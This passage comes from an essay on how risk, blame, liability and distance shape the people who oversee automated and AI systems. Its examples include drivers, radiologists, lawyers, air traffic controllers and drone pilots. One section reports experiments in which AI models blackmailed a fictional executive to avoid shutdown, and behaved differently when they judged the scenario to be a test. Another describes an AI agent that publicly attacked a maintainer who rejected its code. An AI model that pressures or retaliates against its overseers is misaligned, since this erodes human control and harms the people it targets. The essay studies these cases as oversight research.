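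The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that guards were disabled on 27% of machines. The estimate for wood and metalworking was nearly 40%, which shows little sign of progress in the trade the first study examined, though that study counted devices rather than machines. Respondents most often named troubleshooting as the task for which workers disabled guards. They estimated that guards were disabled on 33% of machines where managers tolerated it and 23% where managers did not.

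### Telling compensation from complacency

The operators' "nothing ever happens" is closer to complacency than to risk compensation. An overseer who compensates checks less because she feels that a failure would do less harm or that something else will prevent it, while a complacent overseer checks less because the system has worked well so far. If her safeguard is a backup, compensation lowers the loss, H, in the checking model, while complacency makes her estimate of the chance of harm, p, too low. Both shorten her check, so an observer can't tell from the shorter check alone which is responsible.

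If the overseer learns that her backup has stopped working, compensation should end at once, but complacency may last until the system fails. A driver who chooses a higher speed on her first day with adaptive cruise control may be compensating, whereas one whose attention drifts after weeks of smooth driving is more likely to be complacent. Experiments can also separate the two effects by changing the protection before people have built up a record of experience. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) asked construction workers to lay shingles on a real sloping roof, in a virtual scene that made it seem 20 feet up, with three levels of safety protection. They warn that safety measures can create a false sense of security.

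Unlike complacency, which is unjustified by definition, compensation can be sensible. An overseer with a reliable backup has good reason to spend less time reviewing deletions. She makes a mistake if the backup covers less than she thinks, and she may put others at risk if it covers only her own files.

### How much of the benefit people give up

People usually give up only part of a safeguard's benefit by taking more risk. Seat belts reduce the risk of death in the front seats by 40–50%, and American belt laws saved about as many car occupants as engineers had expected. Dulisse estimated that Britain's belt law increased the number of injured pedestrians and cyclists by 7–13%. Lighting a dark road lets people see further and drive faster, but it still reduces fatal accidents after dark by 64% on average. Anti-lock brakes are the main exception. Like the Munich trial, an Australian analysis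 of police records found no overall change in crash risk.

None of these percentages carries over directly to AI agents. An overseer can stop checking instantly, which is easier than driving twice as dangerously, so she might well give up more of a safeguard's benefit than a driver does.

A safeguard should lead people to take almost no extra risk when they don't notice it or can't change their behaviour in response. Few drivers corner faster because the steering column will absorb energy in a crash. Equivalent safeguards for an overseer are a backup made without her knowledge and a software rule that blocks a dangerous command even if she approves it. The drawback of the hidden backup is that somebody has to tell her about it when she needs her files back.

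## How blame and liability change checking, stopping and reporting

An overseer may lose her job or licence if an employer, court or regulator punishes her for letting harm through, but she may also lose it for stopping the system or reporting what went wrong. What she does depends on both the size of these penalties and the ratio between them.

Suppose a harmful action costs everyone combined $9,900 if it runs, while stopping a harmless one costs $100 in delay. An action with probability q of being harmful is worth stopping when 9,900q > 100(1 − q), that is, when q is above 1%. The overseer weighs her own penalties instead. If her penalty is A for letting harm through and B for a needless stop, she stops the action only when q is above B/(A + B).

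| Her decision | Penalty for letting it pass | Penalty for acting | She acts only if | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an action, with penalties equal to the real costs | $9,900 | $100 | harm is more than 1% likely | sensible stops |
| Stop an action, when her employer punishes delay | $900 | $900 | harm is more than 50% likely | careless approval |
| Stop an action, when she fears a lawsuit | $99,900 | $100 | harm is more than 0.1% likely | needless refusal |
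| Report her own mistake | $10,000 if someone finds out | $1,000 | discovery is more than 10% likely | silence |

An overseer whose employer punishes delay will approve an action that has a 40% chance of doing harm, although running it costs $3,960 on average and stopping it costs $60. An overseer who fears a lawsuit will block an action that has a 0.2% chance of doing harm, even though it is well worth running. Once a mistake has happened, an overseer who reports it pays $1,000 for certain, so she keeps quiet unless she thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that someone will find out anyway.

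Doubling the penalties for both wrongly stopping the system and wrongly letting it run does not change the overseer's threshold for stopping it. It gives her more reason to check first, because a correct judgment now avoids a penalty twice as large. Making one penalty larger than the other mostly changes what she does when she is unsure.

### Having to justify a decision

People with an automated aid can miss things they would easily have seen without one. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students do a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events on the display. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it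 were always right. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to about five more events in 100 than students without it.

In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than the other students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. A less reliable aid led to more mistakes only among students who were not accountable for them.

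Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Only 25 pilots took part, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The pilots may also have felt accountable already, since many people check on them at work. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

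The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that accountability often fails to improve judgment. People who know which view their audience wants to hear tend to shift towards that view, and people who have already committed to a position look for ways to justify it. Accountability made people think harder and more self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion. It also helped if they did not know the audience's views and expected well-informed questions about how they had reached the decision.

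This last condition separates accountability for process from accountability for outcomes, which differ especially when failures are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who approves 100 actions without reading them has a 90% chance of doing no harm. An employer who looks only at outcomes will probably reward her for the time she saved. An employer who picks a few of her approvals at random and asks what she looked at can discover that she isn't reading them, whether or not any caused harm.

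A weakness of process accountability is that overseers can learn to record checks they haven't done. The Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel between warnings did much the same.

### Radiologists, recalls and juries

Doctors often say that fear of lawsuits makes them order more tests. In breast screening, the equivalent of a needless refusal is a needless recall, when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for further examination. A 2005 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues compared what 124 American radiologists said about malpractice with how they had read more than half a million screening mammograms. About 59% said concern about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. But neither having been sued nor worrying about it was significantly associated with recall rates or false alarms.

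One explanation is that radiologists misjudge their own motives. Another is that about three quarters of them were concerned about malpractice, which left few unconcerned radiologists for comparison. The study could not show how they would all have behaved if nobody could sue.

A comparison between countries, however, gives weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits leads radiologists to recall more women after mammograms. Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues found in 2003 that American radiologists recalled about twice as many women as British ones and detected cancer at a similar rate. Lawsuits are one possible reason, but the two countries also train and audit their radiologists differently.

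The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a cleaner comparison in American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue over bad treatment but their family members can. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of liability therefore seems to make doctors more cautious in ways that do little for patients, though the effect is much smaller than doctors' own accounts suggest.

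Jurors may be more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing something that an AI caught. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI had found. For the brain bleed, according to a summary by the radiology-software company AZmed, 50.0% of these mock jurors judged the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that a radiologist who misses what the AI caught may be in more legal trouble than one who makes the same mistake without AI.

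The risk of liability gives a radiologist a reason to follow the AI's flags even when she thinks they are wrong. She gets no credit for dismissing a false alarm, but if she dismisses a correct flag, the AI's output becomes evidence against her. In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable fell to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital that publishes its AI's error rates might therefore make its radiologists more willing to use their own judgment.

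The same team later asked nearly 300 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, an experiment described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% held her at fault when the workflow had her read the scan once, and 53% when it had her read it twice, although she missed the bleed in both cases. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also protect her when the AI misses the abnormality.

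The jurors evidently gave credit for process as well as outcome. This helps a careful radiologist, but a hospital might also introduce second readings to impress a jury, and a tired reader who does them carelessly may find nothing new. Both experiments used short written cases, and the participants did not deliberate together as a real jury does.

### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who uses AI to write a court filing can usually check in a few minutes whether the cases it cites exist, and she is responsible for the filing if they don't. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. News outlets around the world reported the case, so if the threat of punishment were enough to make lawyers check, such filings should have become rare.

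The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about material that AI has invented, usually citations. In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the American entries involving lawyers and found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. The courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, or about a fifth. In the 158 entries that recorded more than a token sum, the median was $3,000 and the largest was over $110,000.

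These counts do not show that sanctions failed. Lawyers' use of AI grew greatly in the same years, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. Without the sanctions, there might have been many more invented cases. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, not every fake citation. Judges may also have caught a growing share of fake citations as they learned to look for them.

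The number of cases has recently begun to fall. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The latest figure is certainly too low, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October. But the decline over the first three quarters looks real, and Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before.

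Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help to settle this. Better AI should reduce invented citations in both groups, but only lawyers have a licence to lose. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), they account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee, a barrister, warns that his figures do not establish how often each group makes such errors. Lawyers also have training and access to legal databases that most other people lack, so any difference in error rates may not be due to the threat to their licences.

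Even a specific threat of punishment has sometimes failed to make lawyers check their filings. In June 2026 the technology writer Masnick described lawyers who were caught by a court citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it. In a Florida case, one lawyer drafted a filing with AI and a second signed it without checking. Either could have prevented the error, and the court fined both.

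Courts are also trying to deter lawyers from hiding their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an American appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction on a lawyer and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In Colorado, a lawyer noticed his fake citations before a hearing but said nothing, then falsely blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In Ontario, a judge dropped contempt proceedings against a lawyer who had admitted her mistake, but they resumed when it emerged that she had not been fully honest.

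The most severe penalties are growing too. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer over an error-filled submission, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026). Fear of such a penalty might make other lawyers check their work, but it might also make someone who discovers a fake citation after filing say nothing and hope the judge won't notice.

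### The operator of Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the software failed. She was looking at her phone and glanced up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB's 2019 accident report describes a system with very little protection apart from the operator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, then waited another second because Uber had programmed a delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew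 of each test car from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and said Uber contributed through poor supervision of operators, weak risk assessment and failure to deal with automation complacency.

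The criminal law divided the blame differently. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a great deal to lose legally, but that did not keep her watching the road. Hitting a pedestrian posed little physical danger to her inside a large car, and the legal risk was remote because she could look at her phone trip after trip without consequence. Her conviction came more than five years after the crash. If a manager had watched the recordings and spoken to her after the first such trip, the penalty would have been much smaller but far more certain.

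### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in Vasquez's position is a "moral crumple zone". Such a person absorbs the blame for the failure of a system she had limited control over, and so protects the system and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

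Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she could have put her phone away. Even so, she alone got a criminal record, though the company's choices had left her as the last protection.

Blaming the nearest person can also weaken everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. Uber could have prevented the death by putting a second person in the car, a decision Vasquez could not make. If the operator bears most of the blame, her employer has less reason to pay for such precautions, which is another case of moral hazard.

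Overseers do not necessarily feel responsible for what others will blame them for. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI had greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, this left participants six, four, two or one to choose from. They could also reject them all, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

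People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option did not hold the AI's developer more responsible in turn, so some of the responsibility seemed to disappear. They also made faster decisions than the other groups, and better ones, because the AI had left only the correct action in the first nine rounds. Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

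Participants in the experiment had nothing to lose, and a real operator with a licence may feel responsible however few options the screen gives her. But the result suggests a limit to what blame can achieve, because an overseer who can only click "approve" is likely to think that the outcome has little to do with her. Her employer can still punish her for it, but she may not expect the punishment and could have done little to avoid it.

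Some philosophers distinguish having to answer for a harm from deserving punishment for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who sets the rules for an AI agent in advance, because she cannot review each action, should answer for the harm it does even if she was not at fault, since she had the opportunity to take precautions. On this view, she mainly owes an account of her reasons. She can give that account more easily if doing so will not end her career.

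### Danish controllers and the right to report a mistake

Aviation has the best evidence on how fear of blame affects reporting. In the 1990s Danish pilots and air traffic controllers could report dangerous incidents to the regulator, but in 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the regulator to disclose what the reports said. Christensen (2007), of the Danish aviation authority, writes that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting incidents, and parliament took up the issue.

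The law that Denmark's parliament passed in 2001 changed the consequences of both reporting an incident and not reporting it. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that a controller or pilot who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over it. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report an incident or reveals the reporter's identity can be fined. An employer may still retrain a controller or take her off duty if the report shows that she is no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

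In the table's terms, the law cut the penalty for reporting from $1,000 to almost nothing and raised the penalty for silence.

The response was enormous. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, gives figures for Danish air traffic control:

| | Year before the new system | First year of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 |
| Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other | 15 | 40–50 |

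The rise from 15 to 980 exaggerates how much more willing people became to confess, because the new rules required controllers to report many kinds of small deviation and technical fault that they had never reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together are a fairer comparison, and they roughly tripled. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) adds that pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75%. It also says the reports soon revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities began to work on the problem.

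Denmark introduced the immunity, the duty to report and a new investigation department at about the same time, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. Something like the reverse happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The judges found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Even so, controllers' incident reports fell by 50%, according to the journalist Moxon. Years later the head of the Dutch air traffic service said the service was still suffering from the effects. Dekker and Laursen (2007) write more generally, in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, that reporting falls sharply, or stops, when the people who report face exposure in court.

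The evidence from both countries only compares counts before and after a change, but reports rose where the threat of blame eased and fell where it grew. Fear of blame seems to have suppressed at least half of the serious reports. A missing report may matter more from an overseer of AI systems than from a controller, because the same model runs in thousands of places and can make the same mistake in all of them.

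### Pressure from employers

An overseer who stops a system delays someone's work, often her employer's. In 2023 the health-news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. According to STAT, managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and those who missed that target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not determine what the insurer would pay for. If STAT's account is accurate, the employees had the authority to disagree with the algorithm but could lose their jobs for doing so.

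From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Clerks may also have left categories unchanged because they agreed with them, and the override rate alone doesn't show how often each reason applied.

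### Simulated blackmail

An AI agent could in principle put pressure on its overseer by itself, but the most extreme evidence so far comes from tests in which no real person was at risk. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments with 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managing a fictional company's email read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and, in other messages, that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

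The researchers designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they knew of no such case in real use. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary overseer will face a threat. They do show that models could work out, without anyone suggesting it, that the person with the power to stop them was vulnerable to pressure. It is also unclear how far the models treated the story as real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was being tested.

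In a 2025 follow-up, Francesca Gomez tested ten models in the same scenario and gave them a way to raise an objection that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from 38.7% of runs to 1.2%. Anthropic has reported that its models stopped blackmailing anyone in this test starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. This is progress, but newer models are also better at recognizing tests, and this one is well known, which may explain some of the improvement.

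A threat can make the overseer much less willing to stop the AI. Without a threat, the overseer in the first row of the table, whose penalties match the real costs, stops an action if it is more than 1% likely to be harmful. If the AI can do her $5,000 of damage whenever she stops it, that threshold rises to 51%.

### A real attack on a reviewer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used plotting library Matplotlib, faced a milder form of this pressure in February 2026. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the same OpenClaw software as Summer Yue's agent, had submitted a change that it said would make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers and required a person to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice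 and protecting his own position.

The agent later posted an apology. Its anonymous owner eventually came forward and said he had neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it appeared. But he had instructed the agent, in a description of its personality, not to back down when it was right. Outsiders can't verify how much he left to the agent, so the case is better evidence of what can happen to a person who says no to an AI system than of what AI systems do unprompted.

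Shambaugh did not own the agent and could not switch it off. He could only refuse its code, and refusing exposed him. Unlike the fictional executive, he had no secret to protect, so he could answer in public, and he did so at length. The project did not accept the code, but he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

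## Overseers at a distance and harm to other people

A pilot who flies a military drone over Afghanistan from a base in Nevada will not be hurt if it crashes, so she is a natural comparison for overseers who share the danger. American military aircraft crash less often with the pilot on board, as we would expect if bodily risk made people much more careful, but moving the pilot to the ground changes much more than the danger she is in.

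### Pilots who stay on the ground

In *When Drones Fall From the Sky* (2014), Craig Whitlock of the Washington Post compared the US Air Force's two main armed drones, the Predator and the Reaper, with two of its fighter jets. He counted Class A accidents, the most serious category, which then included any that destroyed an aircraft or caused at least $2 million in damage.

| Aircraft | Pilot's position | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
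|---|---|---|
| Predator, first dozen years | on the ground | 13.7 |
| Predator, from 2009 | on the ground | 4.8 |
| Reaper, from 2009 | on the ground | 3.2 |
| F-16, same period | in the cockpit | 2.0 |
| F-15, same period | in the cockpit | 1.5 |

The Predator's accident rate fell by 65% while its pilots remained safe, so their safety doesn't explain most of the gap between its early accident rate and that of fighters. The remaining gap has several possible causes. A Predator has one engine and few backup systems, partly because no crew would die if it failed. It depends on a radio link that can drop out, and commanders may send it on flights they would consider too risky for a crew. Measuring accidents per flight hour may make drones look safer than they are, because a drone can fly for 20 hours and land only once, and landing is one of the riskiest parts of a flight.

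In 2006, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues analysed 221 mishaps involving American military drones and found human causes in about 60% of them. In the other 40% or so, it would probably have made no difference if the pilot had been more afraid.

Remote pilots also lose sensory information. Someone in a cockpit can hear the engine, feel the aircraft turn and smell smoke, while a remote pilot has only a camera view and instruments. Whitlock described a Predator that crashed near Kandahar in 2010 because the pilot did not realize she was flying it upside down. She probably would have felt this if she had been on board, though fear for her life alone would not have alerted her to it.

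In a 2006 drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, it is hard to separate the effect of the pilot's being out of danger from the effect of his having less information. The pilot, who was flying a border-patrol drone, switched to a second console after his own locked up. On that console, the same lever adjusted the camera when a camera operator was using it and controlled the fuel when a pilot was. He hadn't moved the lever to the right position before switching, so he cut off the fuel. He saw the drone losing altitude but didn't know why. American accident investigators found that he had skipped the checklist. If he had been on board, he would have had a better reason to go through it, but he would also have heard the engine stop.

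Some aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board. An experiment could have the same people fly such an aircraft from the cockpit and from the ground, with identical instruments and with sound and motion reproduced in the ground station. Any remaining difference in how they fly would be much better evidence about the effect of exposure to danger than accident rates.

Harm to other people can distress remote pilots even when they are safe themselves. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That is well below the rates usually found among troops returning from deployment, but these operators were in no physical danger from the events they watched.

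### Drivers and assistants in another building

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, examined remote driving in 2023. It was concerned that the connection might fail and that a driver looking at screens would know too little about the car's surroundings. It recommended requiring companies to get special permission to drive a car remotely on public roads if the car is beyond the remote driver's line of sight and has no safety driver in it.

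It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad for the time being, because the British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. A remote driver in Britain is not at risk of injury in a crash but can still be prosecuted, whereas one overseas may face little risk of either injury or prosecution. But the commission recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that victims should receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

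Driverless-taxi companies mostly use remote staff in a more limited way. When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars. One assistant can't watch 43 cars at once, so the software has to detect most problems, and the assistant only helps to judge them.

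A remote overseer can still judge wrongly. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. The assistant incorrectly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The mistake endangered children and not the assistant. But drivers in their own cars also pass school buses illegally, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of distance.

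People supervising several vehicles can also miss alerts when they have to steer one. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a copy of a control station that the car-parts company Valeo uses to supervise four vehicles. Sixteen people watched its screens for alerts such as a low battery or a frozen camera picture. When they also had to steer a simulated vehicle, they missed 27.4% more alerts and took about a quarter longer to react.

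Nobody was in danger in either condition, so the participants did worse because their attention was divided. A company that moves its overseers to a control room will often assign each of them more vehicles to save money. Any comparison between these overseers and a driver inside the vehicle then mixes the effect of being safe with the effect of having more to watch.

### Choosing for someone else

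Experiments on risky choices can isolate the effect of exposure better, because researchers can keep the choice the same and vary only whether the person choosing or someone else bears the result. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people took slightly more risk for others, by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a random person choosing for someone else would take more risk than a random person choosing for herself about 53% of the time.

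These averages hide differences in opposite directions. Batteux and colleagues found that the results depended on the kind of decision and on whether people were thinking about gains or losses.

| Decision | Choices for others, compared with choices for oneself |
|---|---|
| Relationships with other people | riskier |
| Medical treatment | more cautious |
| Money to be gained | riskier |
| Money to be lost | more cautious |

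An overseer deals mostly with possible injuries and losses, where people were more careful on behalf of others. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, also found that participants made safer choices about physical safety for a friend than for themselves. They attribute this to social values, arguing that people approve of caution when someone could get hurt and follow that norm more closely when they choose for others.

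The results for money suggest a different explanation. People who face a certain loss often gamble to avoid it. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that they did so most for themselves, less for a friend and least for a stranger. If concern for the other person made people cautious, they should have been most cautious for the friend. They may have felt the loss less when it was someone else's. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017), in which the choices affected real recipients, also found that people's usual leaning towards or away from risk was weaker when they chose for a stranger, but not for a friend.

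How people learn about a risk may also matter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people who learned the odds from experience were more cautious with others' gains than with their own, the reverse of the pattern in the table. The difference disappeared when participants also had a written description of the odds. Overseers usually learn about a system from experience, so this result may apply to them better than the average does.

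None of this suggests that people are generally careless with other people's safety. In 2014 Molly Crockett and colleagues reported that most people gave up more money to spare a stranger electric shocks than to spare themselves. But most of the participants in these studies only had to pick an option, whereas an overseer has to keep looking, and people seem less generous with their effort than with their choices. In 2017 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues reported that people were less willing to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a stranger than for themselves, and that they squeezed with less force for the stranger even after agreeing to do it.

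An overseer with nothing at stake might therefore refuse to approve an action if she knew it would hurt someone, but not read closely enough to find out. Remote pilots do check their instruments, although the checking model implies that such an overseer never would. Concern for others, professional pride and the wish to keep a job must matter a good deal.

### What distance makes easier

Distance may help an overseer think. Threat of shock impaired people's working memory in the experiments described earlier, and a remote pilot with a failing engine can work through the problem without that kind of fear. Distance may also make it easier to accept a loss and stop. People have a weaker urge to gamble with a stranger's money than with their own, and someone who has made a mistake with her own money may take a further risk to win it back.

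Remote overseers are also easier to relieve. If Bainbridge was right that people can watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour, a 20-hour drone flight requires 40 separate watches. A control room can provide them by rotating its staff, but a lone driver on a motorway has to stop the car to rest. However, each newcomer to the control room has to learn what the system has been doing, and staff working night shifts are more tired.

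A remote overseer doesn't have to save herself first either. In September 2009 the Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan and had a fighter jet shoot it down before it left Afghan airspace. It would have considered this less readily with a pilot inside. A driver whose brakes fail might have to choose between hitting a wall and hitting a group of pedestrians, but the remote driver of an empty car can choose the wall without endangering herself.

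This benefit depends on the overseer caring about the people nearby. An organization that is willing to lose a machine may also be willing to send it where it could fall on someone.

### Killed outside the car

A driver who supervises her car's automation protects other people largely by protecting herself. But a crash can kill someone else and leave her unhurt, as happened in the Uber crash in Tempe.

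On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's driver-assistance technology, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The crash looked like another case of a driver failing to catch the automation's mistake.

However, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It went straight on where the road ended at a junction, crossed part of a driveway and hit the house. The driver had minor injuries.

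The driver told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, as Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self Driving* reports. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

If he did pass out with his foot on the pedal, the danger to himself could not have made him a better overseer. If he pressed it deliberately because he found the car too timid, he created the danger himself, at considerable risk to his life. In either case, his pressing the pedal is in question at least as much as the automation. An overseer needs the power to override a system to stop harm, but she can also cause harm with it, and someone who finds the system annoyingly cautious has a reason to override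 it.

Two months later, a Tesla crossed the grass median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's 68-year-old driver. The Tesla's driver had moderate injuries. Police said he had lost control, but Tesla's report to the federal government listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

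That phrase doesn't show whether the system was steering when the car left the road, because carmakers have to report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. Tesla also redacted parts of its report. The driver may have failed to correct the automation, or he may have taken over and then lost control.

American regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The dead include drivers, passengers and people outside the cars, but the national figures don't show how often the victims are outside.

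### Whose safety people want to buy

Surveys suggest that people want their own cars to protect them first, even if they think this is wrong. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports several such surveys. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when participants imagined a law that required cars to make such sacrifices, their median likelihood of buying one fell from 59 to 21 on a scale up to 100.

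Hardly anyone will face that dilemma, and choosing a car is different from supervising one. But a driver who would rather not own a car that might sacrifice her to save others will probably watch a little less closely for dangers to them than for dangers to herself.

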